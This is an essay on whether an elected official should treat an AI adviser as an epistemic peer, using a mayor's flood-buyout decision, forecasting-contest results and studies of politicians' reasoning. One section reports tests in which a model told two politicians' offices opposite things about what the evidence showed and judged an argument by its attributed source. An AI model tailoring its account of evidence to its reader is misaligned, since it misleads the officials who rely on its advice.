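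The two sides can also merge. Ferrario and colleagues argue that a person who successfully makes an AI system her own can form a "hybrid" agent with it, and that this hybrid can be an expert even though the system alone cannot. If the mayor and her AI adviser form such an agent, their dispute is within that one agent, as when someone adds up a bill twice and gets different totals.

The choice of unit matters, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose the town sets 100 yes-or-no questions about past flooding. The mayor alone gets 60 right, and her office gets 80. A general-purpose model that answers each question once gets 60 right, and a system with the town's river data gets 80.

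| | Mayor alone (60) | Mayor's office (80) |
|---|---|---|
| **One answer from a general model (60)** | peers | AI is the inferior |
| **System with the town's data (80)** | AI is the superior | peers |

A fair comparison between the AI and the mayor considers what the town would actually use for the decision. For a buyout that the council will debate for a year, that is probably the full system and the full office. On the night the river rises, it may be the mayor alone and a single AI answer on her phone. A vendor who compares the full system with the mayor alone will report that the AI is better placed, and a sceptic who compares one answer from a general model with the whole office will report the opposite, even though both have accurate figures.

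## Do an AI system and an official have the same evidence?

Even if the town compares its full AI system with the mayor's full office, the two sides have different information about the river and the people who live beside it. This difference alone can make them fail Kelly's same-evidence condition. King (2012) argues in *Disagreement: What's the Problem?* that people rarely meet this condition when they disagree about anything complicated.

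### Why shared evidence is rare

King was replying to a sceptical argument. It holds that you should suspend judgment whenever you disagree with someone you have good reason to regard as a peer. Such disagreements are common on the subjects people care about most, the argument continues, so people should give up many of their dearest beliefs. Most philosophers who discussed the argument concentrated on whether peers really must suspend judgment. King denies that the disagreements are common. Two people have what he calls an acknowledged peer disagreement only if they meet four conditions:

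- Disagreement: one believes the claim and the other believes it is false.
- Same evidence: they have the same evidence bearing on the claim.
- Disposition: they are equally disposed to respond well to that evidence.
- Acknowledgement: they have good reason to think the other three conditions hold.

People usually meet the disagreement condition, but they can fail it without noticing if they use a word differently. Suppose the AI system calls a home "flood-prone" if it has a 1 per cent chance of flooding each year, while the mayor calls it that if it has flooded in living memory. They could argue about how many flood-prone homes the town has while agreeing on every home's flood risk and history.

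King first tests the same-evidence condition by counting only arguments as evidence, since people can at least tell each other their arguments. In one of his examples, two veteran philosophers, Mike and Keith, disagree about whether properties are abstract universals. They had similar training, they both publish on the subject, and they have discussed it at conferences and by letter, but each still knows some arguments that the other does not. King contrasts them with Peter and David, who disagree about free will and take extraordinary care to share their evidence. They read the same books and articles, attend the same conferences, and log their hours of reading and thinking until the logs match. They may end up with the same arguments, but King doubts that many philosophers take such care.

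Broader notions of evidence make it harder for two people to have the same evidence, because they must match on every kind that counts. Suppose intuitions count, and Peter has the intuition that freedom requires indeterminism while David has the opposite one. Peter can describe his intuition, and David can take the description into account, but that does not give David the intuition. The same goes for perceptual experiences. If background beliefs count as well, Peter and David must also share every relevant background belief.

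King allows exceptions for simple subjects and for beginners, such as two students on their first day of organic chemistry, who have very little evidence to share. A critic might still find his standard too strict, just as a laboratory's standard for height would be too strict for a tailor. King replies that in many ordinary disputes the parties are "nowhere near equal" in their evidence, so only a very lenient standard would make them peers. A lenient standard also overlooks that a single piece of evidence can decide a case. For example, two detectives, Holmes and Mason, share all their evidence except one clue, which only Holmes has and which establishes that the defendant is guilty. Holmes can reasonably keep his belief when Mason thinks the defendant is innocent, even though a lenient standard would count them as peers.

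I think the example of the detectives is more relevant to the mayor than the example of the philosophers, because it shows that the amount of evidence each side has doesn't tell us how much their evidence differs. The AI system may have ten thousand pages on river towns and the mayor one telephone call, and the call may settle the question. Like Simpson, though, King doesn't conclude that the mayor may ignore anyone who isn't her peer, since it is often unclear whose evidence is better.

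Matheson, in *Disagreement: Idealized and Everyday*, agrees that peers are scarce. Two fresh runs of the same AI system on the same documents come much closer to sharing all their evidence than Peter and David do. The mayor and her adviser are not two copies of the same system, so they can be peers only under a looser condition. Matheson requires that peers have either the same evidence or equally good evidence. He borrows an example from Christensen in which two people have each conducted a poll on the same issue, with equally large and equally representative samples. Their evidence is different but equally good, so neither has a reason to prefer her own poll.

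### What each side has

The table lists the evidence that the AI system and the mayor's office might have in the buyout dispute. Its last row applies more often to national officials than to mayors.

| Evidence | Who has it at the start | What keeps it from the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Research on floods and buyouts elsewhere | AI system | far too much to read |
| River readings, property files, minutes of hearings | both, if the town connects the system to its records | very little, though both inherit any errors |
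| Events after the cut-off date of the model's training data | mayor, and the AI system if it searches | a search can miss them or return an old page |
| Casework, meaning the problems residents bring to the office | mayor | privacy, and the fact that much of it is unwritten |
| Private talks with landlords and councillors | mayor | promises of confidence |
| Party plans and classified briefings | some officials | loyalty and the law |

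Most of the extra evidence an AI system has is irrelevant to any given question. Matheson compares a physicist with a ten-year-old who disagrees with her about where the nearest Starbucks is. The physicist has far more evidence about the world, but no more about where the Starbucks is. Similarly, training a model on every hydrology journal gives it no evidence about whether a particular family will sell.

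A single fact can also undermine a large body of evidence. Matheson describes someone who has all of another person's evidence plus one such fact. Suppose the town moved its river gauge in 2009 to a wider stretch, where the water rises less, and nobody noted the change in the data. If the AI system infers from the later readings that floods are getting milder, a mayor who remembers the move can discount that inference without knowing any hydrology.

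The AI system also has evidence that it cannot share. Training adjusts a model's weights, and nobody can list the documents that led it to expect eight households in ten to sell. If the mayor asks for its reasons, it will give some, but they may not be what produced the forecast. Similarly, the mayor may have formed her opinion of a landlord over twenty years and now remember only a few of the occasions that shaped it.

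### Knowledge of time and place

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that central planners could never assemble all the knowledge an economy uses. A well-chosen panel of experts might command the best scientific knowledge, but it would lack knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which machine is standing idle. One of his examples is a shipper who earns his living by using space on tramp steamers that would otherwise sail empty or half-filled. Such knowledge goes out of date quickly, and it is lost in statistics because statisticians have to group things that differ in location and quality. A planner's table might show forty houses of similar value on the low ground but omit that one family owns six of them and will sell all six or none.

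Language models weaken part of this argument. Hayek had in mind an authority that receives information as statistics, while the town's AI system can read three hundred pages of testimony from a public hearing without first turning them into averages. Innerarity (2023), in *The epistemic impossibility of an artificial intelligence take-over of democracy*, makes the stronger claim that AI will never be able to take in the context on which political decisions depend, because algorithms need clear categories and politics is ambiguous. This is much truer of programs built from if-then rules than of language models, which interpret ambiguous sentences all the time. Still, no system can use context that nobody has given it, so somebody has to mention the six houses at the hearing.

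The political scientist James C. Scott argued in *The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010), an essay for Cato Unbound, that written records omit so much because officials keep only the details that serve their purposes. People in Durham, Connecticut, call the road to Guilford the Guilford Road, and people in Guilford call it the Durham Road. Each name tells local people where the road goes, but several nearby towns have their own Durham Road, so an ambulance dispatcher needs the state's name for it, Route 77. When foresters in eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony described a forest by its timber yield, they left out the foliage that people fed to animals and the bark that people made into medicines. A property tax file likewise records the house's value but not that a cousin sleeps in the basement.

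People also change what officials can see. France taxed houses by the number of their doors and windows until 1917, so peasants built houses with as few as possible. If landlords in the river town learn that the AI system counts registered tenants, some may stop registering their tenants.

Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998) uses *mētis*, from the Greek for cunning, to mean practical local knowledge. According to legend, a Native American named Squanto told European settlers to plant maize when the oak leaves were the size of a squirrel's ear. Local knowledge can sometimes be passed on in a sentence like this, but Scott suspects that the sentence leaves out most of what Squanto knew. Local planters watched a sequence of signs, including the first skunk cabbage and the return of the red-winged blackbird, and a careful planter would wait if the other signs did not agree with the oak leaves.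 When the mayor types "Elm Street won't sell" into the system, she similarly passes on one piece of what she knows and leaves out the other signs she would check it against.

Some of what Scott calls *mētis* is skill, such as riding a bicycle, which a beginner cannot do at the first attempt just by following written instructions. He counts politics among the activities that need a great deal of *mētis*. Skill belongs more to the dispositional condition than to the same-evidence condition, but it also affects what evidence a person gathers. A mayor who is good at judging people's moods may learn things in a tense meeting that the minute-taker misses.

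The local view is not necessarily better. Scott admits that farmers who experiment without controls often draw false conclusions, and that what works on one farm may fail across a region. Hayek also says that the "man on the spot" cannot decide from his surroundings alone. (The two arguments are so alike that the economist Brad DeLong, in a 1999 review, credited Scott's main points about practical knowledge to Hayek.) The mayor may not have the local view anyway. She is closer to Elm Street than a national minister is, but to its residents she is still a central official.

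### Evidence and social position

Pils and Schoenegger point out in *On the epistemological similarities of market liberalism and standpoint theory* that standpoint theorists share an assumption with Hayek and other market liberals. Both hold that knowledge is scattered through society and that some of it is hard to share. Standpoint theory, which began in feminist philosophy, adds that what people can notice depends on their social position, and that people with little power may be better placed to see how power works. For example, a tenant who has asked three times for a working pump in her basement knows something about the town's landlords that the mayor and the AI system may both have missed.

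If peers must also share a social position, they become rarer still, because two people would have to match in class, race, gender and much else. Some philosophers therefore suggest that peers need only have roughly equal practical access to a common pool of evidence. The tenant's testimony can go into the pool, where the mayor and the AI system can both use it. But if a clerk files the tenant's complaint where neither is likely to find it, they don't have practical access to it.

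Tilton rejects the idea that there are strong limits on what socially dominant people can know about oppression they do not personally experience, and argues that this idea gives them an excuse for ignorance. If she is right, a mayor who lives on the hill can learn a lot by listening to tenants. An AI system has never had a wet basement either, and I see no reason why it could not learn at least some of the same things from what tenants say. Nor does being in a disadvantaged social position automatically give someone authority. Milanovich (2025), in *Distinguishing Situated Knowledge and Standpoint Theory*, defends the view that a standpoint is an achievement, which people reach by examining the beliefs that come with their position. So growing up on Elm Street would not by itself give the mayor a standpoint.

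### What disclosure can and cannot do

The mayor can close much of the gap by telling the AI system what she knows and asking what its forecast is based on. But the system then depends on her, as outsiders often depend on locals, and an outsider with no other source of information is easy to manipulate. Scott illustrates this danger with the film *Witness*, in which a detective can find a boy in an Amish community only with a member's help. A mayor who wants to keep the neighbourhood could mention every family that refuses to move and leave out the ones that have asked about prices.

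For information that stays private, Elga offers a rule. He begins with a weather forecaster whose judgment you trust completely and who has all your information and more. You should treat her as an "expert", which means adopting her probability of rain as your own. Now suppose you have been secretly seeding the clouds, and she puts the chance of rain at 5 per cent. It would be a mistake to adopt her figure, but also a mistake to ignore her. You should believe what she would believe if she knew about the seeding. Elga calls an adviser whom you treat in this way a "guru". If *P*′ stands for the adviser's probabilities and *X* for your extra information, the rule is

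your P(claim, given that the adviser's probabilities are *P*′) = *P*′(claim, given *X*)

The rule suits an AI adviser fairly well because the mayor can ask it conditional questions whenever she likes. If a landlord has told her in confidence that he will sell, she can ask for one forecast if he sells and another if he refuses. She then uses the first, without telling the system which condition is true. The questions still reveal that the landlord's decision matters, so this method does not work for every secret. She also should not type a classified fact into a system that lacks clearance for it, even as one of several suppositions.

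Elga thinks complete deference to anyone's judgment is reasonable only in highly idealised circumstances. His rule for gurus deals with missing information and assumes that the adviser's judgment is sound.

### Pooling evidence and averaging opinions

Suppose the AI system and the mayor both start from even odds on the claim that most households behind the levee would accept a buyout offer. The AI system has records of buyouts in similar towns, which would be four times as likely to turn up if the claim were true as if it were false. The mayor has talked to residents, and what she heard would be three times as likely if the claim were false as if it were true. The AI system is therefore 80 per cent confident in the claim, and the mayor 25 per cent. Assume too that the two bodies of evidence are independent, in the sense that once we know whether the claim is true, neither helps us predict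 the other.

Someone who had all the evidence would multiply the odds:

1 × 4 × 1/3 = 4/3

Odds of 4 to 3 make the claim about 57 per cent likely. Elga's rule gives the mayor the same figure, since it is what the AI system would believe if it had her evidence too. Averaging the two opinions gives 52.5 per cent. The difference here is small, but it need not be, as some other cases show:

| AI system | Mayor | Average | Pooled evidence |
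|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 25% | 52.5% | 57% |
| 80% | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 80% | 80% | 94% |

The second row is like Christensen's two polls, with equally strong evidence on each side. Averaging and pooling agree there, which may be why splitting the difference seems natural in that example. In the third row, each party has independent evidence of 4 to 1 in favour. Their combined evidence is 16 to 1, but the average can never rise above the higher of the two opinions. A mayor who hears that her adviser also says 80 per cent should become much more confident, but she may feel there is nothing left to discuss.

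Two parties can agree that a claim is a toss-up when their combined evidence strongly supports it. Suppose both start out 20 per cent confident in the claim, which is odds of 1 to 4. Each then finds independent evidence that is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, and so becomes 50 per cent confident. When they pool their evidence, they should count the starting odds once and each body of evidence once. This gives 1/4 × 4 × 4, or odds of 4 to 1, so they should both be 80 per cent confident in the claim.

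They cannot work this out from their final percentages alone. They also need to know how much of their evidence overlaps. Suppose the AI system, at 80 per cent, and the mayor, at 25 per cent, have both read the same consultant's report, which favours the claim 2 to 1. The AI system's other evidence must then also favour the claim 2 to 1, and the mayor's other evidence must count against it 6 to 1. Counting the report only once gives odds of 2 × 2 × 1/6, or 2 to 3, which is a probability of 40 per cent. Their opinions have not changed, but the pooled answer has fallen from 57 per cent to 40 and now counts against the claim. Matheson makes a similar point about numbers of people, that a second opinion agreeing with the first deserves less weight if the two are not independent.

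Hayek admired prices because a manufacturer who learns that tin has become more expensive can use less of it without knowing why the price rose. A stated probability is less useful by itself. To combine the AI system's estimate of 80 per cent with her own view, the mayor has to ask the system what evidence the estimate is based on and tell it what she has heard.

Averaging can make sense once they have shared all the evidence they can. Suppose the AI system learns about the mayor's conversations but thinks they count against the claim only 3 to 2, because residents who oppose a buyout are more likely to stop her in the street. It multiplies its odds of 4 to 1 by 2/3 and gets 73 per cent, while she stays at 57. They have no more evidence to share and disagree only about how strong the mayor's evidence is. If they are equally good judges of that, they could reasonably settle near 65 per cent.

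## Who is more reliable on facts and forecasts that policy depends on?

Settling near 65 per cent makes sense only if the mayor and the AI system are equally good at judging evidence, as the dispositional condition requires. The forecasting contests of 2026 compare AI systems with skilled human forecasters, while experiments on officials, most run several years earlier, compare officials with citizens or researchers. None of these studies put the same questions to an AI system and an elected official, so any comparison between the two has to be indirect.

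### The forecasting contests

Metaculus, a website where people assign probabilities to future events, runs a seasonal contest called the Metaculus Cup that is open to humans and machines. In September 2026 AI systems took the top two places, according to an AFP story in The Straits Times, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. Humans came third and fourth among hundreds of entrants. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether an American state or EU country would restrict data centre construction, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The entrants whose forecasts were closest to the truth for longest won the most points.

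The best human forecasters do not necessarily enter the Cup. Metaculus also runs a more controlled contest, in which a team of ten professionals, chosen for their past accuracy, faces a team of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals led by an average of 0.26 points per question. On each question the bots' score is

100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened ÷ professionals' probability for it)

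Suppose the bots give an event a 60 per cent chance and the professionals give it 75. If it happens, the bots score −22. If it doesn't, they score +47, because they gave a 40 per cent chance of that outcome and the professionals gave 25. Scores on individual questions can therefore be far larger than the average gap of 0.26. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large more than nine times in ten.

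The last column of this table converts each season's average into the probability the bots typically gave the actual outcome, as a share of the probability the professionals gave it.

| Season | Professionals' lead (points per question) | Bots' probability relative to professionals' |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | 11.3 | 89% |
| Q4 2024 | 8.9 | 91% |
| Q1 2025 | 17.7 | 84% |
| Q2 2025 | 20.0 | 82% |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 | 99% |
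| Summer 2026 | 0.26 | 99.7% |

Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot in the summer round.

In the previous round, described in *FutureEval Spring Results*, the professionals answered 99 questions, of which 63 were yes-or-no, 27 numeric and 9 multiple choice. Typical questions were whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by the middle of March and how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. The professionals had three days for each question and could read one another's forecasts. The bots had an hour and a half and could not see the professionals' forecasts.

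A mayor who types a question into a general-purpose chatbot may get a noticeably worse forecast than these contests suggest, because the ten bots on the spring team were not ordinary chatbots. Metaculus also entered 65 simple bots of its own, which searched the news and then answered a prompt of about 30 lines, and the best of these came 18th out of 173. Consulting every available bot wouldn't help the mayor either, since Wilson found that a team of all 274 summer bots trailed the professionals by 12 points.

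Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), written by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, attributes most of the bots' success to research rather than good judgment. In half an hour, an AI system can do work that would take the forecaster a week, and for one question Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. The essay also lists flaws in the system's reasoning, such as overconfidence and occasional mistakes with probability. If the essay is correct, an AI system could fall short of a professional on Kelly's dispositional condition and still be as likely to be right, because it has read so much more.

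### Copying the market

Another test is ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with "superforecasters", people with exceptional records of prediction. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and her colleagues found that superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days ahead. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that AI had probably caught up with superforecasters.

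Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that an AI system anchored to market prices will move whenever the market does, even when the market is overreacting to news. *The copier line* supports this objection by reporting that 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench did worse than the market price they were shown, and none demonstrably beat it.

Relying on copied market prices would be a serious problem in the river town, where there is no market price for whether Elm Street will sell. But copying can't be the whole explanation for AI's results. A forecaster who only copies the market price can't profit by betting against it, and one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. He may also have been lucky, and people who lose their bets get less attention. In Metaculus's team contest, the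 bots at least could not copy the professionals' forecasts.

### What the contests leave out

A severe flood is a rare event, and these contests are poor at detecting mistakes about rare events. Suppose the true chance of a flood is 1 per cent a year. The professionals say 1 per cent and the bots say 2. In a year with a flood the bots gain 69 points, and in a year without one they lose about 1. Their average result is

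0.01 × 69.3 − 0.99 × 1.015 ≈ −0.31

If the bots forecast double the true risk of every such event, they would lose only about a third of a point per question, roughly the gap that Wilson could not distinguish from chance. But the difference between a 1 per cent and a 2 per cent risk could determine whether a higher levee is worth the money to the town.

The Cup's forecasts also extend only about four months ahead, while a levee lasts for decades. And its questions are about what will happen, whereas the mayor needs to know what would happen under each of two policies, only one of which the town will carry out. A good forecast of next year's house prices doesn't tell her how much a buyout would change them. Smolin and Wilder came closer to this problem by having models predict the results of social science experiments, but they tested whether the models' answers were consistent with one another.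 None of this shows how accurately an AI system predicts the effects of a policy.

### What officials expect programmes to do

The evidence on how officials predict policy effects is better, although it comes from staff rather than politicians. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, surveyed 400 people, mostly at workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were policymakers, such as programme officers and mid-level ministry staff, and the rest were researchers or employees of aid agencies. In one question, participants assigned probabilities to the possible effects of a hypothetical programme on school enrolment, which stood at 90 per cent. The programme would give families money on certain conditions.

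The policymakers expected larger effects than the researchers did. They were also more certain, even though they said they knew less about such programmes.

As a group, the policymakers may have been about right. In 36 estimates from real programmes of this kind, enrolment rose by an average of 4.4 percentage points, and the policymakers' best guesses were distributed much like those estimates. Their mistake was probably overconfidence, since their guesses differed too widely for all of them to be right to feel sure.

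Vivalt and Coville then showed participants new results and asked them to revise their estimates. Someone who follows the rules of probability revises like this:

new estimate = old estimate + *k* × (study result − old estimate)

The weight *k* lies between 0 and 1. It should be larger the more precise the study is and the less sure the person was beforehand. If a mayor expects a flood-warning scheme to reach 40 per cent of households and a study finds that it reaches 60 per cent, a *k* of 0.5 moves her estimate to 50 per cent. A much smaller study should move her estimate less.

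Participants used a larger *k* for good news than for bad, and they paid too little attention to how precise a study was. Together, these habits could lead them to overestimate an effect by almost 10 per cent and to give a range of likely effects that was 31 per cent too narrow. The researchers were not significantly less biased than the policymakers. Participants responded better to precision when they saw a study's sample size instead of its confidence interval, and whoever writes the mayor's briefings, human or AI, could easily make that change.

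### Reading figures that contradict your views

The clearest test of an elected official's disposition is to give her all the evidence she needs and see whether she reads it correctly. Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues (2017), in *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, did this with 954 Danish city councillors, who run local schools and roads. In one experiment the councillors saw made-up figures for how many parents were satisfied with two schools:

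| | Satisfied | Dissatisfied | Share satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| School A | 107 | 32 | 77% |
| School B | 47 | 9 | 84% |

The councillors did not see the last column, so they had to notice that School B did better even though School A had a larger number of satisfied parents. When the schools had neutral names, roughly three-quarters of councillors chose correctly, and their political views made no significant difference.

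Other councillors saw the same numbers with the schools labelled "public" and "private", a contentious issue in Danish politics. Across this experiment and a similar one about road maintenance, 84 to 98 per cent of councillors read the figures correctly when the answer suited their views. Among those whose views conflicted most with the answer, only 38 to 61 per cent did, and the low end of that range is below the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

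Baekgaard and colleagues gave councillors one, three or five rows of figures about patients' recovery, all favouring the same provider. When the figures favoured the private provider, the councillors' political views had more influence with five rows than with one, although the researchers had expected more evidence to help. When the figures favoured the public provider, adding rows made no significant difference. Ordinary Danes showed much the same bias as the politicians. A later study, *Motivated reasoning and policy information*, found that the bias was harder to correct in politicians than in the public.

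A mayor who has promised to save a neighbourhood could misread a simple table about buyouts, and sending her a longer report may not help.

Legislators' choices also vary in ways that have little to do with the evidence. Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017), in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, gave decision problems to sitting politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel. In one, a well-known problem about a disease, people choose between a certain outcome and a gamble. The problem has two versions with the same outcomes, described as lives saved in the first and lives lost in the second. According to the study's *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”*, 41 per cent of politicians gambled in the first version and 80 per cent in the second, compared with 36 and 71 per cent of citizens.

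Another problem concerned a government loan programme. The department in charge had expected to recover all of its $500 million, but had fallen short by either $50 million or $200 million. It now wanted another $100 million, which it projected would recover both the loss and the new money. Some 84 per cent of politicians voted to continue, compared with 71 per cent of citizens. Sheffer and colleagues take this as a sign that politicians are more inclined than citizens to keep funding a failing programme because of money already lost.

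That may be too harsh. Anyone who believed the projection had a sensible reason to vote yes regardless of earlier losses, and the size of the loss did not significantly affect the vote. The politicians may have trusted the department more than citizens did, though this is a weak defence because the department's last projection had just failed.

### AI advice that changes with the reader

An AI adviser's account of the evidence can depend on who is asking, even though the adviser doesn't face re-election. AlgorithmWatch, a campaign and research group in Germany and Switzerland, tested requests that government staff might plausibly make and describes the results in *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?*. In one test, a model drafted replies to the offices of two German politicians, one centre-left and one centre-right, which had both asked for an evidence-based answer about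 regulating AI. It told the centre-left office that the evidence favoured strong regulation and the centre-right office that the evidence favoured caution, expressing "medium" confidence both times.

The two emails also contained different arguments, so the politicians' names may not have caused the reversal. This hardly matters for the mayor, because she would probably mention her own worries too. At least one of the verdicts was wrong, and neither reader could have told from the reply alone whether theirs was.

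In another test, the researchers asked the model to rate an argument for nuclear power and changed only its supposed source. The argument scored 0.78 out of 1 when it was attributed to a university research institute and 0.58 when it was attributed to the Swiss Energy Foundation, which opposes nuclear power. The model treated it as implausible that the foundation would make this argument. That might be a reason to suspect a false attribution, but it doesn't affect how good the argument is. People often draw the opposite conclusion, because an argument that persuades its natural opponents is probably strong.

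These tests were small, and AlgorithmWatch also found cases where similar changes made no difference, so we can't tell from them how often an AI adviser goes wrong in this way. But they suggest that it could make the same mistakes as the mayor. She tends to misread evidence against the levee. If she tells the adviser that she wants to save the neighbourhood, it may misread that evidence too, and its agreement would then give her very little reason to think she is right.

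The Danish experiment suggests a partial remedy, since councillors stopped favouring their own side when they could not identify it. A clerk could ask the AI system about the buyout without saying what the mayor wants, then ask again while stating the opposite preference. A different answer would suggest that stated preferences influence the system's advice. The clerk could also give the mayor the cost and risk figures under the headings "Option A" and "Option B", though she would probably guess which one was the levee.

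### An indirect comparison

The best AI systems now forecast about as well as professional forecasters, who earn that role by being more accurate than most people. In the experiments described above, politicians handled evidence no better than ordinary citizens. A good AI system is therefore probably more reliable than a typical elected official on short-term questions about public events. An official would be unwise to treat it as a peer on those questions, because it is likely to be her epistemic superior.

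This reasoning has weak points. Reading a table is a different task from forecasting an oil price, and no representative group of mayors has competed in the Metaculus Cup. Some mayors might do well on questions about governments like their own. *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales*, from the academic project Bright Line Watch, presents forecasts from AI systems, experts and the Metaculus community side by side. Its experts are not officials, but a similar exercise that included officials would compare them directly with AI systems.

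The case for the AI system is also much weaker when it comes to forecasting the river. Neither the system nor the mayor has a long record of predicting severe floods there, and a hydrologist's model may be better than both.

### Is it enough to choose good advisers?

A mayor could reply that she doesn't need to forecast floods herself, because she has a city engineer for that and only needs to choose good advisers and listen to them. There is some evidence that local leaders can do this. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2020), a study involving 2,150 Brazilian municipalities, found that mayors and other local officials would pay out of their own pockets to learn the results of policy evaluations, and that they changed their beliefs when they received the results.

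This is a good reply, within limits, but it makes the AI system's possible peer on the flood question the engineer, or the mayor's office as a whole. The office can also inherit its staff's mistakes. Vivalt and Coville point out that senior policymakers often have no time to read research and rely on briefings from people like those in their survey, who were overconfident.

The mayor also faces the problem that the Danish councillors had. They only had to say which of two providers had the better record, using figures someone else had collected, and did not have to forecast anything. Choosing between two advisers by their records is the same kind of task, and the mayor is most likely to get it wrong when one adviser keeps recommending something she dislikes.

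Suppose the AI system is right on 80 per cent of yes-or-no questions and the engineer on 60 per cent, and their errors are independent. They will disagree 44 per cent of the time, and the AI system will be right in about 73 per cent of those disagreements. If the mayor always follows the AI system, she will be right 80 per cent of the time. If she instead settles their disagreements by siding with whichever adviser agrees with her, she needs to be right in about 73 per cent of them to do as well. If her own judgment is no better than a coin toss, she will be right only 70 per cent of the time.

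## Does the official know the voters and the local politics better?

A mayor who accepts that an AI system forecasts oil prices better than she does may still claim to know politics better. She won an election, she meets residents every week, and she could lose her job if she misreads them. Political knowledge means knowing what voters, colleagues and interest groups want, will accept and will do. In the river town, it includes knowing whether residents favour a buyout and whether the council would pay for one. Political scientists have tested how well politicians know what voters want, and the politicians did poorly.

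### How well politicians know public opinion

*Inaccurate Politicians*, by Walgrave, Jansen and colleagues, surveyed 866 national and regional politicians in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland in 2018 and 2019. Each politician estimated what percentage of citizens with an opinion supported each of eight or nine policy proposals then under debate. They answered on an interviewer's computer with the interviewer in the room, so staff could not answer for them. The researchers also surveyed at least 1,000 citizens per country to find the true percentages, and asked citizens to make the same estimates. Swiss politicians did not estimate national opinion, so the results for the general public come from 488 politicians in the other three countries.

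| | Politicians | Citizens | Random guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in estimated support | 17.6 points | 20.9 points | 29 to 32 points |
| Majorities placed on the wrong side, out of 8 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |

The politicians were about three points more accurate than ordinary citizens at judging public opinion. Seventy per cent of their mistakes about majorities concerned proposals with a clear majority, where at least 60 per cent of citizens took the same side. About one in five politicians identified the majority side no better than chance.

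Random guessing is an easy standard to beat. If the true share of supporters is *p*, a guess that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 has an expected error of

(*p*² + (1 − *p*)²)/2 = 1/4 + (*p* − 1/2)²

A random guess is off by an average of 25 points when the public is evenly split and 41 points when 90 per cent agree. We can also use the formula to estimate how well someone would do by answering "50 per cent" every time. In Wallonia, the French-speaking part of Belgium, random guesses were off by 28.6 points, so the average value of (*p* − 1/2)² was 0.036. The average error from always answering "50 per cent" would therefore have been at most √0.036, or 19 points. Walloon politicians, the most accurate in the survey, were off by 15.8 points, which is at most about three points better than someone who knew nothing and gave that answer every time.

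Politicians also misjudged their own party's voters, whose views they might say are the only ones they need to know. The 800 politicians whose estimates of these voters the researchers could check were off by about 20 points. In some countries they were slightly better at telling which side the majority was on, but they typically still got more than two proposals in eight wrong. They also didn't seem to specialise in their own voters, because those who judged these voters accurately tended to judge the wider public accurately too.

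Rank and experience hardly improve a politician's grasp of public opinion. Butler, in *How well do politicians understand what matters to voters*, reports that follow-up studies found no pattern in which politicians understand it better. In the four countries, ministers and party leaders made almost the same errors as backbenchers, and veterans almost the same errors as newcomers. When politicians were asked which colleague best judged what the public wants, more than half chose a current or former leader, but the colleagues they chose were no more accurate than anyone else. A mayor's reputation for knowing her town is therefore weak evidence that she knows it well.

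These tests were hard in some ways. The politicians spent about half a minute on each proposal and had no polls to consult, while a mayor can spend a month deciding on a buyout. The politicians also had to estimate opinion across a whole country or region. But Walgrave and colleagues point out that American legislators were also off by about 18 points when they estimated opinion in their own districts, so a smaller constituency may not help much.

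### Why politicians misjudge voters

People tend to assume that others share their opinions, which psychologists call projection. *Projection in Politicians' Perceptions of Public Opinion* (Sevenans, Walgrave and colleagues, 2023) examines this tendency using the same survey. A politician had a 14 per cent chance of misjudging which side most of her party's voters took when she agreed with them, and a 48 per cent chance when she disagreed. Politicians were better than citizens at avoiding this mistake only in Germany, and in Canada they were worse.

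Projection often produces the right estimate, though, because politicians agreed with the majority of their party's voters about three-quarters of the time. They were wrong in only 20 per cent of cases when they thought these voters shared their view, but in 53 per cent when they thought the voters disagreed with them. Sevenans and colleagues also describe an experiment in which the political scientist Miguel Pereira made politicians aware of projection. The politicians projected less afterwards, but their estimates were no more accurate.

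These figures give a rough idea of what the mayor should think if the AI system contradicts her. She wants to keep the neighbourhood and believes that most of her party's voters do too. If she is like the politicians in the survey, a belief of this kind has an 80 per cent chance of being right. Suppose the AI system is also right 80 per cent of the time on such questions, and its errors are independent of hers. When it says that most of these voters want the buyout, the odds that she is right are

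(0.8 × 0.2) : (0.2 × 0.8) = 1 : 1

On those assumptions the two are conditional peers about her voters, and she should be 50 per cent confident.

American politicians made a more systematic error. Broockman and Skovron (2017), in *Bias In Perceptions of Public Opinion Among Political Elites*, collected 3,765 survey responses from state legislators and candidates in 2012 and 2014, asking what share of people in their own districts would support various policies. Politicians in both parties thought their districts were more conservative than they were, and Republicans were further off. Some of the 2014 results were:

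| Proposal | Actual support in the average district | Politicians' average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Background checks for all gun sales | 84% | 48% |
| Ban on assault rifles | 57% | 39% |
| Legal same-sex marriage | 57% | 50% |
| Police questioning of suspected illegal immigrants | 38% | 50% |

Yet the same politicians were roughly right about how much support for a policy differed from one district to the next, even though they misjudged the overall level. A mayor with this kind of error could know that Elm Street is more attached to the neighbourhood than the streets on the hill, and still overestimate opposition to the buyout on all of them. Her estimates would be a good guide to where opposition is strongest, but they wouldn't reliably show whether most residents are opposed.

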